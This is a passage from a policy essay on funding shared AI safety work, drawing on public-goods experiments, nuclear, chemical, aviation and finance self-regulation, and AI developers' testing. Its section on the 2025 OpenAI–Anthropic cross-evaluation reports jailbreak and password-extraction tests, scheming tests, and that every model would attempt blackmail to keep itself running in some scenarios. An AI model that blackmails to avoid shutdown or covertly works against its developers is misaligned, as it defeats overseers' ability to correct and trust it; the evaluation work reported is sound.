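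If a more concerned developer tries to discipline free riders by threatening to end joint projects, its rivals may therefore see the threat as a way to make them bear the burden of its own worries. The same threat may work better coming from a company that is no more concerned than they are.

### Following a leader who has little to lose

Players may also respond to a good example. *Leading with(out) Sacrifice?* (Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2009) compared teams in which one member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the rest. In some teams this member still lost money by contributing, while in others they gained. The other members cooperated more when this member's contribution was a sacrifice.

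By analogy, a developer that publishes a test it needed anyway may get little in return, because rivals can reasonably assume it would have paid for the test regardless. They may respond more to a sacrifice, such as publishing an embarrassing incident report that no law required.

Sacrifice can be expensive for the leader, however. Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021) review experiments in which one member gives first and the others see how much. Followers tend to give more when the leader does, but often not enough to cover the leader's cost. In some studies, leaders ended up worse off than followers, and sometimes worse off than members of groups with no leader. A small first contribution can also do harm, because it encourages others to give little.

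*Voluntary leadership* (2013) describes an experiment in which many participants volunteered to lead even though it cost them money on average. Some seemed to care about the others, and some seemed to want a personal benefit that might not be financial. Rivas and Sutter (2008) found that volunteers were much more effective than leaders the experimenters appointed.

Unequal stakes may weaken this effect. Yu and Kocher (2020) used groups of four in which two members had a higher return than the other two, but nobody could profit by giving alone. Leadership made only a small difference to contributions, whether leaders volunteered or were appointed. Volunteers set better examples than appointed leaders, especially volunteers with the lower return, but followers also took more advantage of them. This partly supports Pamela Oliver's finding that the least interested should go first, though they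 might not want to if followers will take advantage of them.

In Rivas and Sutter's experiment, groups gave more when their leader could exclude members than when the leader could reward them. This fits the theory of clubs, though the threat of exclusion works only if the leader is willing to carry it out.

Going first can also give others information. In experiments where only the leader knew how valuable the group account was, the others took an early contribution as a sign that it was worth supporting, and total giving rose. When everybody knew the value, the leader's example made no difference. AI developers are often unsure which dangers are real and which tests work. A company with good evidence might therefore influence its rivals by spending its own money, even if they don't admire it or feel obliged to match it. This would require that the rivals trust the company's judgment and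 that the company not profit from being copied.

### When one contribution is enough

The outcome in all these games depends on the total that players give. Players in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments had the most trouble with best-shot games, where only the largest contribution counts.

In the volunteer's dilemma, an extreme case of the best-shot game, one volunteer provides the good for everybody. Each player would rather volunteer than go without it, but would prefer that someone else did. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* reports no support for the conjecture that the player with the lowest cost volunteers most often, either in the original experiment on this question or in a new one that included groups of three.

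So when several developers could each profitably build a test, the one best placed to build it may not do so. Public statements about who is building what would help prevent both gaps and duplicate work.

In weakest-link games, the lowest effort determines the whole group's result. When experimenters let one player choose publicly before the rest, some groups reached a higher level of effort, but most stayed at a low one. Varian's theory predicts a better outcome than this when players move in turn. An early adopter of a safety standard may persuade some rivals, but it shouldn't count on persuading the last holdout.

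### From students to companies

The players in Amsterdam went home with an average of €13.76. When Marwell and Ames multiplied the stakes by five, average giving fell from 42% of tokens to between 28% and 35%, depending on the analysis. First-year graduate students in economics gave only 20%. More than a third of them refused to say what a fair contribution would be or gave an answer too complicated to classify. Executives who decide how to spend shareholders' money may well behave more like the economics students than like the high-school students.

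Companies also decide in groups. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag*, teams cooperated much less than individuals in a study of cooperation between rivals, apparently because teams were less willing to risk being exploited. When the researchers gave a strong advantage to whoever was already in power, almost nobody cooperated, so the difference between teams and individuals disappeared. An AI developer that expects an early lead to last may be similarly unwilling to cooperate.

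Because of these differences, the generosity of less concerned players is the result least likely to carry over to AI. The large contributions of players who gain from contributing even when no one else does should carry over better, because they depend less on goodwill. But competition, which the ordinary game leaves out, could reduce those contributions too.

Punishment also requires players to know who has contributed. In the laboratory, they see exactly how many tokens each member gave. Developers can see which tests a rival has published but not how carefully it uses them, and they may never hear about its near misses. If they can't identify the free riders, they may punish the wrong company or nobody. Punishment doesn't necessarily work less well in larger groups. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* (Xu, Cadsby and colleagues) found that it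 improved results more in groups of 40 than in groups of 4, as long as the return to each member stayed the same.

Reuben and Riedl's players also knew one another's returns, so the member with the most to gain couldn't pretend to be less interested. A developer may get a better deal from its rivals by understating its interest, but it then loses the influence it would have had by warning them honestly.

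Some features of real companies should make cooperation easier than in the laboratory. AI developers have reputations to protect and no agreed end to their dealings, whereas laboratory players are usually anonymous and know when the game will end. The heads of AI companies can also talk in person, and face-to-face conversation generally raises contributions in experiments.

Companies can also sign contracts, which the basic game doesn't allow. Suppose the high-benefit player in Amsterdam had promised each of the others 15 tokens for contributing all their tokens. If both accepted, each would have ended the round with 45, more than the 40 either could get by being the only one to refuse. The high-benefit player would have kept 60, twice what it earned when it was the only contributor.

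## The record of nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance

Companies can also hire inspectors and answer to regulators. Firms in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance have supplied one another with inspections, incident data and standards this way, in some cases for more than forty years. Their records are harder to interpret than the experiments because nobody assigned companies to a scheme at random and much else changed at the same time.

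### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study that found that electric utilities as a group lost market value after the accident, including those that had nothing to do with it. A company that loses value when a rival has an accident gains by making its rivals safer. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and the sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

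Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO throughout its existence, according to INPO's own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO therefore didn't depend on a keen minority. Its 22 members pay most of its annual budget of about $110 million, or roughly $5 million each on average. Dues rise with the number of sites and reactors a member has, so those with more to lose pay more, which is close to what Olson and Zeckhauser recommended. Member companies and similar organisations also lend INPO about a third of its technical staff, and INPO expected another 650 or so employees to join short visits in 2025.

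The institute supplies all three shared safety goods. It writes standards that go beyond the legal minimum. It collects members' reports of equipment failures and other events and passes on the lessons. When several plants show the same weakness, it issues recommendations that all members are expected to meet. A team that includes employees of other companies inspects each plant about every two years. Between inspections, INPO's staff track measures such as the performance of individual components and the number of events at each plant, as Jeff Place, an INPO executive, explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

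INPO's members have several reasons to take its inspection findings seriously. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the results, where those with poor plants explain to their peers what went wrong and how they will fix it. One chief executive told Claims Journal, in *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), that he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but knew less about his coal plants. INPO also sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a plant's score affects its owner's premium. If a member still doesn't respond, INPO can go to the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed particular problems.

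All of this happens in private. Members may not share INPO's reports outside their companies or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and INPO withholds the details of each plant's evaluation even from other members. It argues that plant staff wouldn't speak frankly otherwise. As a result, the public can't check whether a bad plant is getting better. But if a company breaches federal rules and doesn't report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), INPO makes sure that somebody does.

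The regulator may be the most important part of the arrangement, since peer pressure alone had a much weaker record, at least with the most stubborn member. Rees describes Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that INPO had criticised for years without much result. In 1987, the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that one disclosure led to a shutdown order.

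According to Claims Journal, US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. INPO reports that the median for a closely related measure was above 93% at the end of 2024, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. But these figures can't show how much INPO contributed to the improvement. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners had raised output by about 10%. Running time is also a better measure of reliability than of safety, although a well-run plant tends to have both.

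That overlap probably helps explain why companies keep paying. In Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. An average member would therefore recover the cost of its dues if INPO helped it avoid one such shutdown every two years. Few companies had to be altruistic, or even very worried about their neighbours, to think membership was worth the money.

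Camacho found that only one of nine newcomers in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, and an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these firms have never operated a reactor, so they do not yet have one that could be shut down, but an accident at one firm could still hurt all the others. INPO has invited newcomers to help adapt its methods to their designs, which may persuade more of them to join as they get closer to producing power.

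The NRC plans to inspect plants less, partly because its chair, Ho Nieh, considers the industry's own safety culture strong. This is the reverse of the crowding out in the earlier examples, since here the government is cutting back because private firms supply the good. Fewer inspections may save money, but if Rees was right that INPO's authority rests partly on the NRC, a weaker NRC could eventually weaken INPO too.

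### Chemicals

The chemical industry offers better evidence, because many companies stayed out of its scheme, Responsible Care. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. King and Lenox cite polls in which most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, made all its members adopt Responsible Care.

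King and Lenox describe ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. A company could have met the requirement for continuing reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had. One of its board members described the approach, which was partly due to antitrust law, as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

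Large, well-known companies were especially likely to take part, as were companies that made little besides chemicals. King and Lenox cite Du Pont as an example of Olson's privileged member, a company that depended so much on the industry's reputation that joining made sense whatever others did. However, companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members, since they had the most to learn from better-run competitors and to gain from a respectable label.

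To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the amount they calculated as normal for its size and branch of the industry, so that a small, dirty plant would not look better than a large, clean one.

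Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. In their simpler models, members improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself, but that comparison relies on firms that joined or left, and few did in those years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. This may be because the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it.

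Firms chose whether to join, so any comparison of members with non-members is suspect. If companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, which might make Dow more likely to join and so bring all its plants into the programme, but wouldn't by itself make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner.

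The corrected result was worse for Responsible Care, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of cuts. The method fails if cleaner technology at one Dow plant spreads easily to another, and the size of the estimate varied considerably between versions of the study. But neither this study nor the one by King and Lenox found that the programme had reduced pollution.

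In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, the same two economists found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, found a much smaller fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller fall would save $180 million a year. Both methods found that membership reduced accidents, but their estimates differ too much to say by how much.

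The programme may have helped with accidents and not with pollution because companies themselves suffer more from accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, so a manager who learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to do it. Routine emissions mostly harm people downwind. If this explanation is right, sharing good practice was enough where firms already wanted to improve, and the lack of penalties mattered where they didn't.

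Responsible Care did protect its members' reputations. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry more after Bhopal, and less once the programme existed. Investors may have been right to distinguish more carefully between companies, if members really were having fewer accidents. But companies that share less of the blame for one another's accidents have less reason to care about one another's safety.

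In 2002, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced an overhaul of the programme. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that laws and regulations covered 13% of the codes' original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Under the new system, independent auditors had to certify every member by the end of 2007 and again every three years. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credits King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

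Adding outside auditors made no measurable difference. In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The most likely reason is that the standard was undemanding, so even an honest audit gave companies little reason to change. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its own goals, but didn't hold it to any level of emissions.

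Offshore oil had a related problem, because the American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's safety standards and was also its chief lobbyist in Washington. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for nuclear power. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) concluded that lobbying had compromised the standards. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet. The government had adopted many of them as regulations, so the regulations were weakened too. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked on offshore rigs was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

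### Aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots.

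The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began receiving reports in 1976. The FAA pays most of the cost, so the system did not need airlines that were willing to fund it.

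A selective incentive, in Olson's sense, persuades people to report. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and sends NASA a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the violation stays on record. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. Someone who never reports can still read everything in the database but gets no protection after a mistake.

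NASA had received more than two million reports by the mid-2020s and was receiving about 100,000 a year. The reports revealed a hazard in the way controllers gave altitudes digit by digit. Pilots often confused "one zero thousand" with "one one thousand" feet, more often than any other pair. A single airline would have blamed a few careless pilots, but thousands of reports from different airlines showed that the wording was at fault. Voluntary reports are still a poor measure of how often something happens, because a rise may only mean that more people are reporting.

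Airlines later began to pool data that didn't depend on people reporting their own mistakes. In 2007, the FAA and the industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which combines recordings from aircraft with reports by airline employees. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the combined record of the others but can't look up a particular competitor, and the FAA can't use the data to punish an airline. These rules deal with two of the main fears that keep competitors from sharing incidents. Carriers responsible for almost all US commercial flights take part.

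Flying has become far safer, but shared data can't explain most of the improvement. According to the oil spill commission's report, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. Much of that improvement came before 1976 or from better aircraft. Boeing had strong private reasons to pay for safety improvements, because only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s. The commission also praised the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers' engineers approve parts of their companies' designs. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators blamed that practice for some of the oversight failures.

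A good pool of data also doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 occasions near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner were within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These records existed before the collision, but the Federal Aviation Administration hadn't moved the helicopter route.

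### Finance

Banks share warnings about cyberattacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. It opened in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to create such a center. Members pay fees that rise with their size. A bank that discovers a malicious program or a fraudulent address can tell the others, anonymously if it likes, and specify how widely they may share the warning. Outsiders don't receive the restricted alerts, which makes those alerts a club good. But members that never share warnings get much the same alerts as members that do.

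Most evidence on how much members contribute comes from a different system, which the US Department of Homeland Security set up for companies and agencies of all kinds to use for free. The department's inspector general found that only a handful of the roughly 250 non-federal participants shared any threat data in 2018. The volume of data fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important contributor, itself a government agency, stopped sharing. Participants could join with little effort and gained nothing by contributing, which is close to the worst case in the theory. Free riding is probably less severe in private centres, because they charge fees and their members know one another.

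In 2016, eight of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup, set up a smaller body alongside the broad centre to analyse threats to the financial system as a whole and to work more closely with the government. Each had a very large stake and could see what the others were contributing. Smaller banks gain if these eight prevent an attack that would have spread, but they don't see all of the analysis.

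Rules for stockbrokers work very differently. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which AI developers have taken as a model for their planned standards body, is a private organisation that writes rules, inspects firms and punishes those that break them. It took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor registered with the government in 1939 under a 1938 law. Brokers could avoid joining until Congress ended that option in 1983, and almost any firm that deals in securities with the public must now be a member. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individuals, and their fees pay for most of its work.

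A voluntary club has no power over a member that leaves, but a broker that leaves FINRA has to stop serving the public. Expulsion is therefore a far more serious threat than it was in Responsible Care. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. A federal appeals court made that supervision more important in 2024, when it ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't use such power without oversight.

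Compulsory FINRA membership has not eliminated misconduct. Using FINRA's public records, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of these were repeat offenders. Half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that half found new jobs in the industry within a year. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a member, and neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered his enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008. There is no similar group of brokers outside the system, so nobody knows how much worse brokers would behave without it. Outsiders can at least measure misconduct from FINRA's public records, whereas INPO keeps its scores private.

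### Conditions and outcomes

| Scheme | Who takes part | Who checks | Consequence of falling short or staying silent | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All US nuclear operators | Peers and INPO staff, with the NRC behind them | Questions from other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible suspension | Large gains in reliability, but no comparison group |
| Responsible Care before certification | Members of the trade association | Each company itself | Almost none | No fall in pollution compared with non-members, but fewer accidents |
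| Responsible Care after certification | Members of the trade association | Outside auditors, who look at management systems | Loss of certificate | No detectable effect of certification on pollution or accidents |
| NASA's reporting system | Anyone working in aviation | NASA analysts, for content only | No protection from a penalty | About 100,000 reports a year; effect on accidents unknown |
| Homeland Security's threat data | Any organisation that signs up | Nobody checks contributions | None | Very few outside contributors |
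| FINRA | Nearly all brokers serving the public | FINRA, under the SEC | Fines, suspension or exclusion from the business | 7% of advisers with a misconduct record; no comparison group |

The table fits the theory fairly well. Firms contributed where they got something for it, such as fewer shutdowns or protection from a fine, and did much less where they could enjoy the benefits anyway. Outside checks helped only if the standard demanded something. But four industries, chosen because they are well known, can't show that any of these conditions caused the results. INPO had few members, large private benefits, an insurer and a powerful regulator all at once, so their effects can't be separated. Most of these schemes also began because of government pressure or a disaster. None is a clear case of a few worried companies paying for everyone else, although the big chemical firms and the eight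 banks come closest.

AI would also be harder to organise than nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspection every two years can catch a plant in decline, but an AI developer may release several models in those two years. American AI developers also compete with Chinese ones for customers. INPO runs one of the four regional centres of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and two Chinese power companies belong to it, but they don't compete with American utilities. Even so, INPO reports that US export controls have reduced what it can share abroad.

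Anyone can copy an open-weight model, which is the hardest difference from these industries to get around. The NRC can shut down a reactor, and the SEC and FINRA can keep a broker from trading. But once a developer has released a model's weights, expelling the developer from a club, or even closing the developer down, does not remove the copies already on other people's computers.

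## The record of AI developers on testing

No body inspects every AI developer the way INPO inspects every American nuclear plant, but AI has a growing stock of shared tests. The theory predicted that a few strongly concerned developers would supply the testing methods and that developers would use them unevenly. The record fits the prediction about use, but only partly fits the one about supply, because governments, charities and universities have produced many of the best-known methods.

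### Two rivals test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models that would have interfered with the other's tests.

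In one of OpenAI's tests, the model's instructions contained a secret password, and a simulated user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. Claude also did slightly better than o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the developer's instructions. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In tests of whether models make up facts, Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made up more facts. In tests of scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

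Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models by having AI agents hold thousands of long simulated conversations with them, and by building scenarios by hand that gave a model the chance to do harm. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarizes Anthropic's half of the exercise, reports that Claude and o3 refused far more consistently than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when simulated users wanted help with drugs, biological weapons or terrorism. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if a scenario made this easy and tempting enough. On most measures, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4.

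Felstead argues that such testing helps a company avoid its own blind spots. OpenAI's experience supports this, since Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and other odd behaviour that OpenAI had not made a priority.

However, a test designed for one company's models may not work well on another's. OpenAI's human testers had found some of their prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then reused those prompts on Claude. A prompt that exploits one model's weakness can easily miss another's, so Claude's good results on that test were partly to be expected. Anthropic's tests, by contrast, favoured its own models, because most used a text format that didn't suit OpenAI's models and Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the answers. A company that copies a published test may therefore need to do much more work before its results mean much. OpenAI concluded that shared software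 and more standardisation would make future exercises easier.

The results also came too late to affect the release of any model in the exercise. SQ Magazine noted that both companies did the testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1, and that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. A company that tests a rival's model through the rival's service needs the rival's continued permission.

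In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* suggested that the two companies might test each other's models again. That September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* described a partnership that also included Google DeepMind. But by early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have published a second set of results. If the three companies are now testing one another's models privately, those models may be safer, but other developers can't learn from the results.

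### Free tools and a small fund

Developers have also released test tools that anyone can use. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. OpenAI has published MLE-bench, which measures how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering, and Google DeepMind has released some of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta released CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests, in 2023. Meta has sounded much less worried about catastrophe than Anthropic, so that worry isn't the only reason to publish a test. A company that gives away its models may also want people who build on those models to be able to check them.

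Anthropic has also paid outsiders to develop tests. The Stack pointed out in *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* that it wasn't clear how Anthropic would share the results with the rest of the industry.

One of the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports covers frontier capability assessments, which test whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, or act dangerously on its own. The Forum calls the report a snapshot of current practice. A newcomer can learn from it how the leading companies test, but still has to write the questions and find experts to judge the answers. For some biological risks this is unavoidable, because publishing the questions could help an attacker.

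The Frontier Model Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. The fund limited its support to research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, reported more than $5 million for 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals.

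One project was a laboratory experiment to test whether AI helps novices do advanced biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* explains that one group would have AI assistance and the other only the internet, and that independent security experts would review the results before publication. This is a good use of a common fund because the experiment is expensive, any developer can learn from the answer, and a company that ran it alone might face suspicion if it found no danger. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial with this design, in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the 153 novices completed a core set of tasks.

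The fund may not last. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The last call for proposals listed on an earlier version of the fund's page closed in January 2025. The current page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, lists two rounds of grants and plans for the "remaining funds", which suggests that the donors are spending what is left rather than adding to it.

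Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the whole fund, including the philanthropists' share, in less than two hours. The comparison shows how little four of the richest potential contributors put into a common pool, although it leaves out companies' in-house spending on safety testing, which is probably far larger.

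OpenAI later gave almost as much by itself to the Alignment Project, a British research fund. It committed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also gave support, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, about 900 times that commitment.

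### What governments and universities supplied

Britain has probably done more than any other government to supply shared tests. Its AI Security Institute started in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and by 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running tests. Inspect now includes a large library of ready-made tests, and METR and another testing group, Apollo Research, have adopted it.

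The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The United States has an economy about eight times as large as Britain's and most of the leading developers, so on size alone it would be expected to pay much more. But Britain seems more worried, and Olson and Zeckhauser expected what a country pays to depend on its level of worry as well as its size.

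Neither institute can do its most important work without the developers' cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. The Decoder had already reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised early access. The two institutes then jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. These arrangements are voluntary, and the company still decides whether to release the model. In April 2026, Hashim argued in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the public was at the mercy of companies "grading [their] own homework".

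CAISI may also be too small for the job. Some of the people planning the industry's new standards body doubt that CAISI has the resources, so they want the new body to add its own tests, according to the Chinese report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

University researchers and non-profit groups have supplied many of the tests that appear in companies' own safety reports. Stanford researchers built Cybench, which gives AI agents 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The Center for AI Safety and its partners wrote WMDP, a multiple-choice test that measures a model's knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks without requiring it to give instructions.

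The clearest evidence against the prediction about supply comes from MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 companies and research organisations. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which uses about 24,000 prompts to check how chatbots respond to 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. This broad group produced a serious shared test even though many of its members were probably only moderately concerned. But any company with a chatbot already worries about these hazards, because a bad answer can bring lawsuits and embarrassing headlines. Tests for rarer and much larger dangers have come mainly from a few companies, government institutes and charities that are unusually worried about them.

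### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI says it has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said it had given assessors early and near-final versions of o3.

By 2026, some testers thought they needed more than access to a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught OpenAI's July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

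Anthropic went further than OpenAI in this direction. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but said the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each group the material it considers necessary for a particular assessment. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models could covertly work against OpenAI. They can't publish what employees tell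 them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compared to contract work.

Both companies can require redactions, and Anthropic did so in the first major report from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave METR's overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other developers could check little of the reasoning. Anthropic said that it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable worry, especially for a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly, but the redactions are also an example of rivalry limiting what a developer shares.

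Another model, drawn from accounting and consulting, is for the company to hire its own examiner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. If spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, about 20 times the AI Safety Fund's total initial funding. Most of the direct benefit will go to Anthropic, although Accenture could later sell what it learns to other developers.

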